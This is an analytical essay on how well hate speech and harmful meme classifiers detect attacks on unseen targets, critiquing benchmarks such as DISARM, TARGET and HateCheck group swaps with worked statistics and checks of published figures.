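A classifier can treat a partly seen target's name as evidence of harmlessness, as with the governor who appeared only in harmless memes. Suppose a classifier adds a score for the text to a score for the name and flags any total above zero. If an attack's text scores +1.5 and its target is wholly unseen, the name adds nothing and the classifier flags the attack. If training has given the name a score of −2, the total is −0.5 and the classifier misses the same attack. Every training example with that name is harmless, so none of them raises the name's score.

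Sharma and colleagues made their harmless training pairs from harmful memes, which could strengthen this effect. A partly seen target appeared in training only alongside hostile content, always with the label "harmless", so the classifier could learn to disregard hostile text whenever the name appears. The effect might be weaker for a politician who appeared only in friendly posts, because the classifier could link the label to the friendly wording instead of the name.

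Sharma and colleagues suggest a "possibly induced bias" against recognising attacks on partly seen targets. The text component's results fit that idea, since it caught 11 of 27 attacks in Set B (recall 0.41) and nine of 16 in Set C (0.56). But four more catches in Set B would have removed the difference, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 14 points in favour of the partly seen targets to 42 points against them. The vector component caught almost nothing in either set, so its results cannot show whether the bias exists.

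Results for the other classifiers in the comparison were inconsistent. Six of the ten had lower recall in Set B than in Set C, but seven did better in Set B when measured by recall minus false positive rate. The full DISARM classifier had almost the same recall in both sets.

This comparison also depends on whether Set B includes Set C, which is uncertain. If it does, only 11 attacks in Set B were on partly seen targets, and the text component caught two of them. That would be stronger evidence that harmless mentions hurt detection, but it would still come from very few memes. If the true recalls were 41% and 56%, a tester would need about 170 harmful pairs in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

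A better test would compare three versions of the classifier: one trained with attacks on the target, one with only harmless mentions of it, and one with neither. Other posts would replace those left out, and all three versions would classify the same test posts. If the second version missed more attacks than the third, the harmless mentions would be the cause.

### Losses in larger models

Recent studies of larger models, including Wang and Song's test with swapped group names, measure related effects, but none of those described here compares the same model trained with and without examples about a target.

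*Classification is a RAG problem* comes closest to showing what happens when new groups appear. F1 for hate flags alone was lower on new groups, such as furries, than on HateCheck's original groups. It fell from 0.996 to 0.923 for OpenAI's service, from 0.887 to 0.420 for Llama Guard and from 0.851 to 0.143 for Google's Perspective. Counting flags for any kind of harm raised the scores on the new groups to 0.968 for OpenAI and 0.597 for Llama Guard, so some of the apparent misses were attacks that the services had flagged as harmful but not as hate. A service could also be correctly following a policy that doesn't protect furries, whatever its training data contained.

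Two 2026 studies show that large, varied training sets help. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on 36 collections at once. It outperformed models trained on one collection at a time in 14 of 17 tasks, averaging 70.3 against 68.0. Zhang and colleagues found that training on all 34 groups in their data worked better for poorly detected groups than training on one such group alone. The full set had about 67,000 posts, or roughly 2,000 per group, so the improvement could come from its size as well as its variety. In both studies, the larger training set still included the data relevant to the test, so the studies measure the benefit of adding other data. The loss from removing a target could still be large.

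A matched test on a model of this size is feasible. Edman and colleagues trained their four-billion-parameter model on some 650,000 examples in about a day on one Nvidia H100 processor. At that rate, one run with all ten groups and ten runs that each left one out would take about eleven days, and repeating every run three times would take about a month. Training data with target labels on the harmless posts would be harder to obtain than the computing time. The model would still have been exposed to the group in pretraining, so the test would measure only the loss from removing the labelled examples.

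## Testing pretrained models with swapped and invented targets

Removing a target from the labelled training data does not remove what a modern classifier learned about it in pretraining. Most classifiers now start from a language model trained on a large part of the public web, which contains plenty about politicians, religions and nationalities. Even if a tester deletes every labelled post about a senator, the model will still associate the senator's name with a party, a career and probably years of insults.

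For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model encountered the test targets during pretraining. A platform preparing for an election needs to know how its classifier will handle candidates who are missing from its labelled data but familiar from the press, and it can find out by testing on such candidates. The same test is poor evidence of how the classifier will handle someone who was unknown until last week. A high score could mean that the classifier recognises attacks on anybody, or only that it had already learned what it needed about these particular candidates during pretraining.

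### How pretraining inflates scores on "new" words

Researchers who study sentence structure have measured a similar effect. In COGS, a benchmark in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas, some words appear in only one grammatical position in the training data. "Hedgehog", for example, is the subject of a training sentence and the object of the test sentences. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) pointed out that a pretrained model's pretraining text almost certainly contains such words in both positions. They replaced the words with invented strings, such as "bahufowu", and searched the pretraining text to confirm that the strings were absent. The accuracy of T5, a pretrained language model, fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%.

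*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and confirmed the result. Replacing the words sharply lowered the accuracy of pretrained models but not of models without pretraining. A model without pretraining starts with no information about either "hedgehog" or "bahufowu", so replacing one with the other did not put it at a disadvantage.

However, a failure to generalise does not explain all of T5's drop in accuracy. Kim and colleagues also tested the invented words in the same position as in training, where the model did not have to generalise. Accuracy there was 70% to 78%, compared with 97% for real words. In new positions it was 74% to 80%, compared with 96%. Invented words therefore reduced accuracy as much in a familiar position as in a new one, perhaps because T5 had to reproduce an odd string in its answer. A moderation classifier only has to return a label,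 so its accuracy might drop less.

A harsher version of the test added each invented word to T5's vocabulary as a new unit with no learned meaning. Accuracy fell to between 6% and 32%. A smaller pretrained T5 scored 28%, while an otherwise identical model without pretraining scored 75%, which suggests that the new units conflicted with what the model had learned in pretraining. On a platform, the software splits an unfamiliar name into familiar pieces instead of treating it as a new unit, so a moderation test should add invented names as ordinary text, without changing the vocabulary.

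The problem also affects models that match images to text. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues built synthetic test sets of fully seen, partly unseen and fully unseen combinations, and accuracy fell from each set to the next. For three existing benchmarks, they estimated which combinations were familiar by checking for overlap with COCO, a public image collection that stood in for the training data. Someone testing moderation classifiers could similarly count how often each target's name occurs in an open web corpus, then check whether recall is higher for the more frequent names.

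### Finding targets that the model does not know

The most realistic unknown targets are people and organisations that emerged after the model's training cutoff. There are few of them, and they stop being unknown once the next version of the model is trained on text about them. A provider may also update a commercial service without announcing it, so the tester cannot be sure of the cutoff. New people also often belong to groups that the training data already covers. If an unknown politician is attacked for being Muslim, for example, the training data already contains similar abuse.

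A topic can also be new to hate speech datasets without being new to the models. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on New-Wave Hate, a benchmark of six topics that emerged after researchers had collected the older datasets. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Model | Anti-Asian hate | Russia–Ukraine war | Age | Masks | Vaccines | Capitol riot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 81.5 | 52.1 | 39.0 | 54.7 | 57.9 |
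| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.9 | 71.6 | 40.8 | 29.8 | 34.5 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 82.8 | 74.0 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 65.2 | 49.8 | 58.4 | 59.9 | 55.0 |

The commercial models did well on abuse about race or nationality, which definitions of hate speech usually cover, and badly on abuse about masks or a riot, which those definitions usually omit. The definition that Zhang and colleagues gave the models that labelled their data also leaves out age. A model that applied such a definition correctly would miss much of what this benchmark counts as hate. Novelty is a poor explanation for the low scores, because disputes over masks began at about the same time as the pandemic wave of anti-Asian hate, and developers trained all the tested models years later.

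Some of the published figures also conflict. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 1% on the Capitol riot and an F1 of 41.4. With recall *r*, F1 on the hateful class cannot exceed 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which is about 2% here, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two describe different things.

Training on 540 synthetic examples about the six topics raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall F1 from 61.0 to 76.7. This is not a matched comparison, because the original model received no other examples in their place. The new examples may also have taught the trained model the benchmark's definition as much as its targets.

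Invented names are easy to produce, and they are certain to be new if a search finds no real person with the same name. But they only suit attacks that make sense without background knowledge. A post that mocks a politician by alluding to an old scandal has no equivalent for someone who doesn't exist. Invented names can also suggest a sex, an age or an ethnicity, so a test needs many of them. Invented groups are also difficult to use because no policy specifies whether a nonexistent people or religion is protected.

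Rare groups avoid that difficulty. For example, a policy that covers nationality covers Mongolians, and labelled datasets contain few attacks on them. But web text contains a lot about Mongolia, so a pretrained model has still learned about Mongolians.

The fourth approach is to keep the sentence fixed and change only the target. If the verdict changes, the wording around the name cannot be the reason. A swap by itself shows whether the classifier is consistent, not whether it can handle new targets, so the choice of names matters. Suppose a tester fills the same 300 hateful sentences with three kinds of name:

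| Name inserted | In labelled data | In pretraining data | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians attacked in the training posts | Yes | Yes | 88% |
| Politicians absent from the training posts | No | Yes | 83% |
| Invented politicians | No | No | 71% |

A test that used only real politicians would show a loss of 5 points. The invented names show a further loss of 12, which would matter for a newcomer whom nobody has written about. The tester should run harmless sentences through the same swaps, since a classifier may also raise fewer false alarms about names it doesn't know. Politicians differ in reputation as well as familiarity, so the tester would still need to retrain the classifier with and without the missing labels before attributing the first 5 points to their absence.

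### The TARGET benchmark

TARGET, the benchmark in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, uses rare groups and tests new targets separately from new insults. The researchers started from PLEAD, 3,535 real posts in which annotators had marked the target, the threat and other parts. They used these parts to generate U-PLEAD, a training set of about 364,000 synthetic posts, and then wrote tests containing parts or combinations that U-PLEAD lacks. The new protected groups include Mongolians and veterans.

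The classifier must choose one of five labels: dehumanising comparison, threat, derogation, support for hate crimes, or not hateful. The score is micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every post gets exactly one label. A threat labelled as derogation therefore counts as an error, even though a platform would have caught the post.

Four of the eight tests concern ordinary targets. The other four, marked "b", concern hateful organisations and movements that a post might support. The scores are for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, trained either on PLEAD alone or on the same number of posts with 75% of them from U-PLEAD:

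| Test | What is new | Correct labels in the test | PLEAD only | 75% U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target | Hateful and harmless | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| 2 | Hostile phrase | Hateful and harmless | 56.4 | 56.9 |
| 3 | Phrase rejecting the hostility | Harmless only | 59.4 | 70.6 |
| 4 | Target and hostile phrase | Hateful and harmless | 50.6 | 52.5 |
| 1b | Hateful organisation | Support for hate crimes only | 24.0 | 32.7 |
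| 2b | Phrase of support | Support for hate crimes only | 55.3 | 44.7 |
| 3b | Phrase rejecting the support | Harmless only | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| 4b | Organisation and phrase of support | Support for hate crimes only | 24.8 | 28.5 |

The paper summarises the eight scores by their geometric mean, which the two lowest scores pull down. These means range from 46.2 to 50.3 across Gemma and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with and without U-PLEAD. Both models scored above 75 on PLEAD's test set when trained on PLEAD alone.

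Wrong labels alone could account for about half of that fall of 25 to 30 points, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole fall to new targets. The abstract describes TARGET's posts as manually validated, but an expert inspected only 800 of the 10,593 and judged 76.25% of those labels to be correct. Suppose a classifier is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent of the errors in the labels. It would match the correct labels on 57% of all posts and might match a wrong label on up to 6% more, so it would score between 57% and 63%.

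Comparing the tests with each other gives a better idea of the effect of new targets. Models trained on PLEAD scored 4 to 6 points lower with new targets (test 1) than with familiar targets and new hostile phrases (test 2). However, "new" in TARGET means absent from U-PLEAD, and many of the new hostile phrases came from PLEAD, so these models may have seen those phrases in training. The tests work as designed only for models trained entirely on U-PLEAD, for which the difference between the two tests was between −0.3 and 3.6 points.

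So these models do only slightly worse on a new group, at least when the hostility is explicit. This would be expected if they had already learned what Mongolians and veterans are during pretraining. The results do not show that they would do equally well on a group missing from the pretraining data. The tests also contain different posts, so some of the small differences may be due to how hard the posts are to classify.

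New organisations had a much larger effect. Gemma trained on PLEAD recognised 55% of posts supporting familiar hateful organisations and movements, but 24% of posts supporting new ones. To recognise such a post, the classifier has to know that the organisation is hateful, and the wording of the post might not reveal this. Some of the new entries are odd choices, though. One post attributes an approving remark about rape to the ancient philosopher Xenophanes, and it isn't clear that a classifier is wrong if it doesn't treat him as a hateful entity.

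### What balanced training data change

U-PLEAD pairs every target with every kind of hostile phrase equally often, and spreads both evenly over the labels. Real posts lack this balance because attackers use different insults for different groups. A classifier trained on real posts may therefore recognise a threat only when it is aimed at its usual target.

A simpler experiment in the same paper supports this. The authors trained Gemma to mark the threatening words in a post. Trained on PLEAD, it scored 73.8 on PLEAD's test posts but 56.6 on U-PLEAD's, even though every threat had appeared in its training data. For example, it marked "should be shot" when the victims were lesbians but missed the same words in a post about Indigenous Australians. Trained on U-PLEAD, it scored 76.1 on U-PLEAD and 73.0 on PLEAD. The PLEAD-trained classifier failed on new combinations of parts that were in its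 training data, which is a reason to test new targets with old insults as well as new ones.

Replacing three-quarters of the training posts with U-PLEAD raised the mean score by 2.5 to 3.4 points on TARGET as a whole and by 1 to 4 points on the test with new targets. The largest gain in the table above was on harmless posts that quote hostility to reject it. Gemma had wrongly labelled 41% of these as hateful, and the synthetic data cut that to 29%.

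The improvement came with worse results elsewhere. On PLEAD's own test set, the ordinary classifiers' score dropped by 12%. A second kind of model, which marks the parts of a post and then derives the label from fixed rules, lost less than 2%. But the Gemma version of that model wrongly labelled 37% of rejecting posts as hateful, up from 24%. Training on U-PLEAD made it mark more threats and insults, including ones the writer was condemning. When trained on U-PLEAD alone, the ordinary Gemma classifier had a mean of 41.9, compared with 46.2 without any synthetic data.

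Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from covering more groups in their synthetic data while keeping the amount of data constant. They trained DeBERTa-v3, a small pretrained model, on 10,000 posts from a single generator. Average F1 on four outside benchmarks was 72.4 when the posts covered five groups and 74.7 when they covered 34. The paper's text gives these scores as 69.1 and 75.8, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Both sets of scores suggest that labelled examples about more groups help even when pretraining has covered those groups.

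### Swapping groups in HateCheck

In September 2026, Wang and Song ran their HateCheck swap test on four commercial language models. They put each of seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants) into 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, which gave 2,947 sentences. Each model returned a label, a confidence and a brief reason.

To measure the effect of the group, they calculated an excess error for each group *g*:

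excess(g) = average over templates of [error on g − average error on the other six groups]

The error is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. If a model misses a hateful template for women and for one of the other six groups, that template adds 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 to the total for women. If the model misses it for all seven groups, it adds nothing, because the template is hard whichever group it names.

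| Model | Hateful templates with differing verdicts | Excess misses for women | Missed templates where the reason changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 points | 22 of 30 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 points | 9 of 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 points | 4 of 6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 0.6 points | 0 of 2 |

All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck, so this usual summary measure did not show these differences. For MiniMax, the excess for women is small enough to be due to chance.

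The last column counts templates using the models' stated reasons. Wang and Song included a template if the model's reason for a miss was that the sentence was personal or didn't attack a group, but its reason cited protected status when the same template named another group. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same words hate speech when they were about trans people. Wang and Song sorted the reasons by searching for set phrases, so the counts are approximate. They also acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its verdict.

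Some of these swaps change more than the target group. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. A threat to murder "that woman" could well be personal, and a human moderator might also treat the two sentences differently. This objection does not apply to "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the excess for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 attacks that it had caught before, on the ground that immigrants were not on the list.

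A tester who adds a new group to the test but not to the written policy may therefore record misses caused by the policy rather than the classifier. It is safest to name the group in the policy or to run the test both with and without the group named there.

### Differences between groups in current detectors

Low recall for a group is not proof that the group was absent from the training data. Women and immigrants are among the groups that people write about most, and Hy4 still missed more attacks on them than on others. The same caution applies to published results by group, such as those that Zhang and colleagues give for Meta's Llama Guard 3. They tested it on HateBenchSet, a collection of 7,838 texts that language models wrote about 34 groups:

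| Category | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| National origin | 82.7% | 93.4% |
| Disability | 81.2% | 89.4% |
| Race | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| Gender | 77.3% | 92.4% |
| Sexuality | 73.0% | 84.4% |

Llama Guard 3 missed 27% of the hateful texts about sexuality and 15% of those about religion. The two categories contain different texts, so the difference could come from the training data, but also from subtler attacks, the labels or Meta's definition of hate. Putting each group's name into the same sentences would rule out subtler attacks as an explanation.

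Precision is harder to compare across categories than recall, because it depends on how much of each category is hateful. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study that produced HateBenchSet and generated a new version of the dataset. Religion had the highest share of hateful texts in both versions, which alone would raise precision for that category.

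Their work also shows how labeling errors can create apparent differences in a detector's performance between groups. They used GPT-5-mini to label the new texts after comparing its labels with human labels on the original dataset, where its F1 was 0.959 for texts about Christians and 0.754 for texts about Asian people. A detector tested against GPT-5-mini's labels could therefore appear worse on texts about Asian people even if it made no more mistakes on them than on texts about Christians.

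Becker and colleagues found that, among texts about gay people, Google's Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of 15%. In one of the harmless texts, the speaker said they were glad to be gay. All but one of the detectors tested had the same problem. Becker and colleagues suggest that the word "gay" triggered the false alarms because of its history as an insult. If so, the detectors failed because the word appeared too often in the hateful posts they were trained on, not because the target was missing from their training data.

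The counts need checking before anyone relies on them. The problem did not appear when Becker and colleagues reran the analysis on the original study's results, and they attribute it to the thresholds they had chosen. But the one detector without the problem, BERT-HateXplain, was one of the two whose thresholds had changed most. The counts are also too large. Perspective is reported to have flagged 595 texts about gay people, but the new dataset contains only 314, and the original has 911 for all sexual orientations together. A mistake in sorting texts by group could explain both the excess and the false alarms.

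## Judging a claimed improvement on unseen targets

Readers can test many claims about unseen targets using only the published tables. Sharma and colleagues' claim for their meme classifier, DISARM, is a good example because their tables are unusually detailed. These are its macro-F1 scores beside those of the best rival on each test set:

| Test set | DISARM | Best rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
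| A: seen targets | 0.785 | ViT (image only), 0.764 | 2.0 points |
| B: targets not seen as harmful | 0.650 | ViLBERT, 0.578 | 7.2 points |
| C: wholly unseen targets | 0.641 | MMBT, 0.514 | 12.7 points |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that DISARM generalises well to unseen targets. As the targets become less familiar, DISARM's lead grows, but the number of harmful cases shrinks.

### Count the harmful cases

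Test Set C contains only 16 attacks, and DISARM caught about 11 of them, a recall of about 0.70. A classifier that catches half of such attacks on average would catch 11 or more out of 16 about one time in ten.

A confidence interval gives the range of true recalls that fit the result. The Wilson interval suits small samples. For a measured recall *p* on *n* harmful cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its centre and half-width are:

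centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 11/16 = 0.6875 and *n* = 16, the centre is 0.651 and the half-width is 0.207, so the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.86. Averaging over five training runs doesn't narrow it, because every run is tested on the same 16 attacks.

The drop in recall on new targets is just as uncertain. DISARM's recall is 0.86 on Set A and about 0.69 on Set C. If the two sets are separate, the 95% interval for the drop runs from roughly zero to 42 percentage points.

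On Set C, DISARM caught about two more attacks than MMBT and raised 13 fewer false alarms. The reduction in false alarms accounts for roughly three-quarters of DISARM's lead in macro-F1 and is better supported, since Set C has 76 harmless pairs. Two extra catches are too few to show that DISARM is better at detecting attacks on unseen targets.

To measure a recall of about 0.70 to within 5 points, a tester needs this many harmful cases:

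n = z² × p(1 − p) / 0.05² = 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025 ≈ 320

With Set C's mix of harmful and harmless pairs, that means a test set of about 1,850 pairs. Small test sets remain common. *KID* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports new best results on several meme datasets, one of which has a test set of 124 memes, where a five-point lead would be a difference of about six memes.

### Count the targets too

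These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but a classifier tends to catch or miss attacks on the same target together. If it misses one attack on an unfamiliar governor because it ignores the governor's name, it will probably miss the next one too.

Suppose a test has 320 attacks, 40 on each of eight targets, and the classifier's recall on them is 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45% and 35%. Overall recall is 70%, and the formula for independent cases gives a range of about 65% to 75%. But a different set of eight targets could easily have included two more with recall around 35%.

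Resampling by target allows for this:

1. Draw eight targets at random from the eight in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the attacks on each target drawn, counting them twice if the target came up twice.
3. Calculate recall on this new sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

In this example the range is about 56% to 84%, nearly three times as wide. Even this range is a little too narrow, because eight targets are too few to show how much targets vary. With targets this uneven, a margin of error of 5 points would require about 70 targets with 40 attacks each. Collecting more attacks on the same eight targets would hardly narrow the range.

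A claim about unseen targets in general needs a test on many of them, because a test on a handful can show only how the classifier handles those few. A paper should therefore report how many targets its harmful cases cover and give recall for each one.

### Allow for wrong labels

Annotators often disagreed about who was harmed in Sharma and colleagues' memes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.48 before consolidation, when they settled their differences, and 0.64 afterwards. The second score suggests that some of the memes could reasonably have had a different label, though it doesn't mean that 36% of the labels are wrong.

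With only 16 harmful pairs, a few wrong labels can noticeably change the recall. If two of the 16 are really harmless, DISARM's recall is 11/14 (79%) if it flagged neither and 9/14 (64%) if it flagged both. Errors among the 76 harmless pairs could matter more. If four of those are really harmful and DISARM flagged one of them, its recall is 12/20 (60%). The Wilson interval doesn't account for labeling errors, because it treats every label as correct.

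### Check the arithmetic

Accuracy must equal the two recalls weighted by class size, and DISARM's printed accuracy on Set A fails this test. Its recalls imply:

(316 × 0.86 + 296 × 0.81) / 612 = 0.836

The same calculation for all three sets gives:

| Test set | Recall, harmful | Recall, harmless | Implied accuracy | Printed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.836 | 0.781 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.768 | 0.740 |
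| C | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.750 | 0.739 |

Averaging over runs cannot cause the mismatches, because the class weights are the same in every run. Rounding can explain a difference of at most about 0.005.

The tables give 45 results, covering fifteen classifiers and variants on three sets. In 38 of them, the printed accuracy matches the accuracy implied by the recalls to within rounding. DISARM is the only system for which the two disagree on all three sets. The largest discrepancy is for a competing system, MM Transformer, whose recalls on Set B imply an accuracy of 0.54, while the table prints 0.777. If the printed figure were correct, MM Transformer would be the most accurate system on Set B, ahead of DISARM.

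Accuracy also equals the average of the precision on flagged pairs and the precision on passed pairs, weighted by how many pairs the classifier flagged and passed. For DISARM on Set A, both precisions are 0.74, so accuracy should be about 0.74. This relation is only approximate when the figures are averages over several runs. The table therefore supports three different accuracies: 0.84, 0.78 and 0.74.

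These differences are large enough to affect the claim. If the recalls are right, DISARM's macro-F1 on Set A is about 0.84, and it leads ViT by 7 points instead of 2. If the precisions are right, its macro-F1 is about 0.74, and it trails ViT by about 2 points.

On Set C, the printed precision on harmless pairs is 0.86, so 14% of the pairs that DISARM passed were attacks. Since it correctly passed about 58 harmless pairs, it would have missed about nine attacks. With a recall of 0.70, it could have missed only five. Nine misses would mean a recall of 0.44.

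The DISARM paper's abstract reports a cut in the "relative error rate" of up to 9% "absolute", although a reduction is normally either relative or absolute. In the paper's comparisons, DISARM's accuracy is 2.9 points higher than ViLBERT's on Set A, 7.9 points higher than ViLBERT's on Set B, and 15.2 points higher than MMBT's on Set C. None of these differences is 9 points, though their average is 8.7.

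A reader should look for a correction before relying on a mismatch like this. There is none in the paper's ACL Anthology record or in Sharma and colleagues' code repository. The mismatch concerns only the printed tables. It doesn't show which figures are wrong, or that DISARM performed worse than its developers believed.

### Ask what the method saw

A target can be absent from the labelled training data and still have influenced the classifier. Ludwig and colleagues tested three ways of adapting a hate speech classifier to a new category of target, and all three use unlabelled posts about that category.

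- **MixUp** blends the classifier's internal representations of two posts, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and trains it to give a verdict blended in the same proportion. Unlabelled posts have no correct verdict, so the classifier's own prediction takes its place.
- **Adversarial adaptation** adds a second network that tries to tell from a post's representation whether the post concerns the old category or the new one. The classifier learns representations that defeat this network, which pushes it towards features that the two categories share.
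- **Curriculum labelling** lets the trained classifier label the new posts itself. It adds its most confident verdicts to the training data and retrains from scratch, then repeats the process with a larger share of the posts until it has used them all.

For each method, Ludwig and colleagues measured macro-F1 on the new category and on a third category that supplied no posts at all. The averages were:

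| Training | Category with unlabelled posts | Uninvolved category |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | no such posts used | 0.450 |
| Translated copies and balanced classes | no such posts used | 0.475 |
| The same, plus MixUp | 0.476 | 0.481 |
| The same, plus adversarial adaptation | 0.496 | 0.487 |
| The same, plus curriculum labelling | 0.498 | 0.488 |

The headline gain of 10.7% is the relative improvement of curriculum labelling over plain training, equal to 4.8 points of macro-F1. More than half of it comes from the translated copies and balanced classes, which need no posts about the new category. Adaptation adds the remaining 2.3 points.

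On the uninvolved category, the gain over plain training is 8.4%, and adaptation contributes 1.3 points of it. These figures are the better estimate for a target that nobody has written about yet. The two columns differ by about one point, which is the benefit of having posts about the target itself. MixUp did slightly better on the uninvolved category, so it gained nothing from those posts.

Curriculum labelling can also reinforce a classifier's mistakes. When a classifier trained on posts about race was adapted to religion, its score on religion fell from 0.52 to 0.51. Ludwig and colleagues found that it had learned to treat the phrase "hate jews" as evidence against hate speech, which they attribute to training on its own wrong predictions. A developer without labelled posts about the new target would have no way to notice this mistake or to choose between the three methods.

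Using unlabelled posts is reasonable for a platform, because once a new target starts to attract attention, the platform can collect posts about it long before anyone has labelled them. But if a paper compares a classifier that used such posts with one that didn't, it should not credit the whole difference to better generalisation.

The question of whether the test targets were really unseen also applies to synthetic training data such as U-PLEAD, whose generator may have written about those targets, and to methods that learn from a few examples. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) built 5,000 memes that combine ten target communities with 25 forms of hate. Models that were accurate on standard datasets did little better than chance on these memes. The proposed remedy uses 500 memes to learn adjustments to a model's internal activity, and it raises macro-F1 by about 30 points.

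Those 500 memes come from 50 base memes, which suggests ten versions of each, one for every community. If so, the remedy's adjustments were learned from data covering every target in the test, and the 30-point gain measures how well the remedy handles new memes about familiar communities. Testing it on unseen targets would mean learning the adjustments from eight communities and measuring the gain on the other two.

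### Ask what the measure rewards

Some methods aim for equal treatment of targets as well as accuracy. In 2024, Chen and colleagues developed GetFair, which tries to stop a classifier from relying on who a post is about, including targets absent from its training data. It works in four steps:

1. BERT turns the post into a vector that represents its content.
2. GetFair looks up a ready-made vector for each word in the target's name and averages them.
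3. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the settings of another network, turns the name's vector into a filter for that target.
4. The filter removes information about the target from the post's vector, and a classifier judges what is left.

GetFair creates each filter using only the vector for the target's name, so it can produce a filter for a target absent from its training data. During training, another network predicts the target from the filtered vector, and GetFair adjusts the filter to make those predictions fail. An extra rule makes similar names produce similar filters, so a filter for "Muslim" should resemble the one for "Christian".

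GetFair is limited on truly new targets because it needs a label identifying whom each post is about and a useful vector for the target's name. In the experiments, human annotators supplied the labels. A politician who became known after the vectors were made will not have a useful vector.

Chen and colleagues tested GetFair on pairs of held-out groups, such as Muslims and white people, in each of two datasets. They measured evenness by how far the error rates for each target *t* in the set of targets T differ from the overall rates:

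nFPED = (1/|T|) × Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

nFNED = (1/|T|) × Σ |FNR − FNR(t)|

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of attacks missed, and |T| is the number of targets. If two equally large groups have miss rates of 30% and 40%, the overall rate is 35% and nFNED is 0.05, half the difference between the groups. The two measures are then combined into harmonic fairness:

HF = 2 × nFPED × nFNED / (nFPED + nFNED)

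Lower is better for all three measures, and a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect score on the first two. Its false positive rate is 100% and its miss rate is 0% for every group, so neither rate differs between groups.

One of the rival methods, LWBC, came close to doing this. These are the results on the Measuring Hate Speech data with religion and sexuality held out:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | HF |
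|---|---|---|---|
| LWBC | 0.505 | 0.669 | 0.0046 |
| GetFair | 0.711 | 0.659 | 0.0055 |
| Flag everything | 0.501 | 0.668 | no differences |

LWBC has the best HF of the six methods compared and a slightly higher F1 than GetFair. The test set had 1,496 hateful posts and 1,489 harmless ones, so LWBC's accuracy and F1 imply that it caught nearly all the hateful posts but wrongly flagged about 99% of the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues point out that LWBC gained evenness by losing accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.69, so its scores carried some information, but that information was lost when the threshold turned the scores into labels.

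The harmonic mean causes a separate problem. In F1 it stays close to the worse of two scores, but here it stays close to the better one, so a small difference in false alarms can hide a large difference in misses. On the other dataset, from Jigsaw, with women and Black people held out, two rivals had similar total differences but very different HF scores:

| Method | nFPED | nFNED | HF |
|---|---|---|---|
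| THSD | 0.0013 | 0.0838 | 0.0026 |
| LWBC | 0.0202 | 0.0671 | 0.0311 |

THSD's HF is twelve times better than LWBC's, even though its miss rate for a group differed from its overall rate by an average of 8 points. GetFair's HF in this test also looks good, at 0.0023, despite an average difference of almost 6 points in misses. Reporting the larger of the two differences would avoid this problem.

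GetFair's accuracy is stronger evidence in its favour. It beat the next best method by 5 and 7 points in the two Jigsaw tests, each with more than 11,000 posts. But with age and disability held out from the other dataset, it led by 0.1 points on 559 posts, a difference of less than one post.

Even the good results leave much to improve. In the first Jigsaw test, GetFair's accuracy and F1 imply a recall of about 70% and a false positive rate of about 23%. At those rates, only 3% of flags would be correct where 1% of posts are hateful, even though the rates look reasonable on a test where half the posts are.

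A classifier's average result across targets can improve while its results on some of them get worse. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) found that training on a wider range of targets generally lowered a meme classifier's results on individual targets. Anyone claiming better generalisation therefore needs to report recall and the false positive rate for each held-out target.

### The four checks on a newer claim

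In *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim the best results to date on memes from outside the training data. Their method, RA-HMD, fine-tunes an image-and-text model to place memes with similar meanings and the same label close together. To judge a new meme, it finds the 20 most similar memes in a labelled database and takes a vote of their labels, giving closer matches more weight. A platform can add memes to the database without retraining the model.

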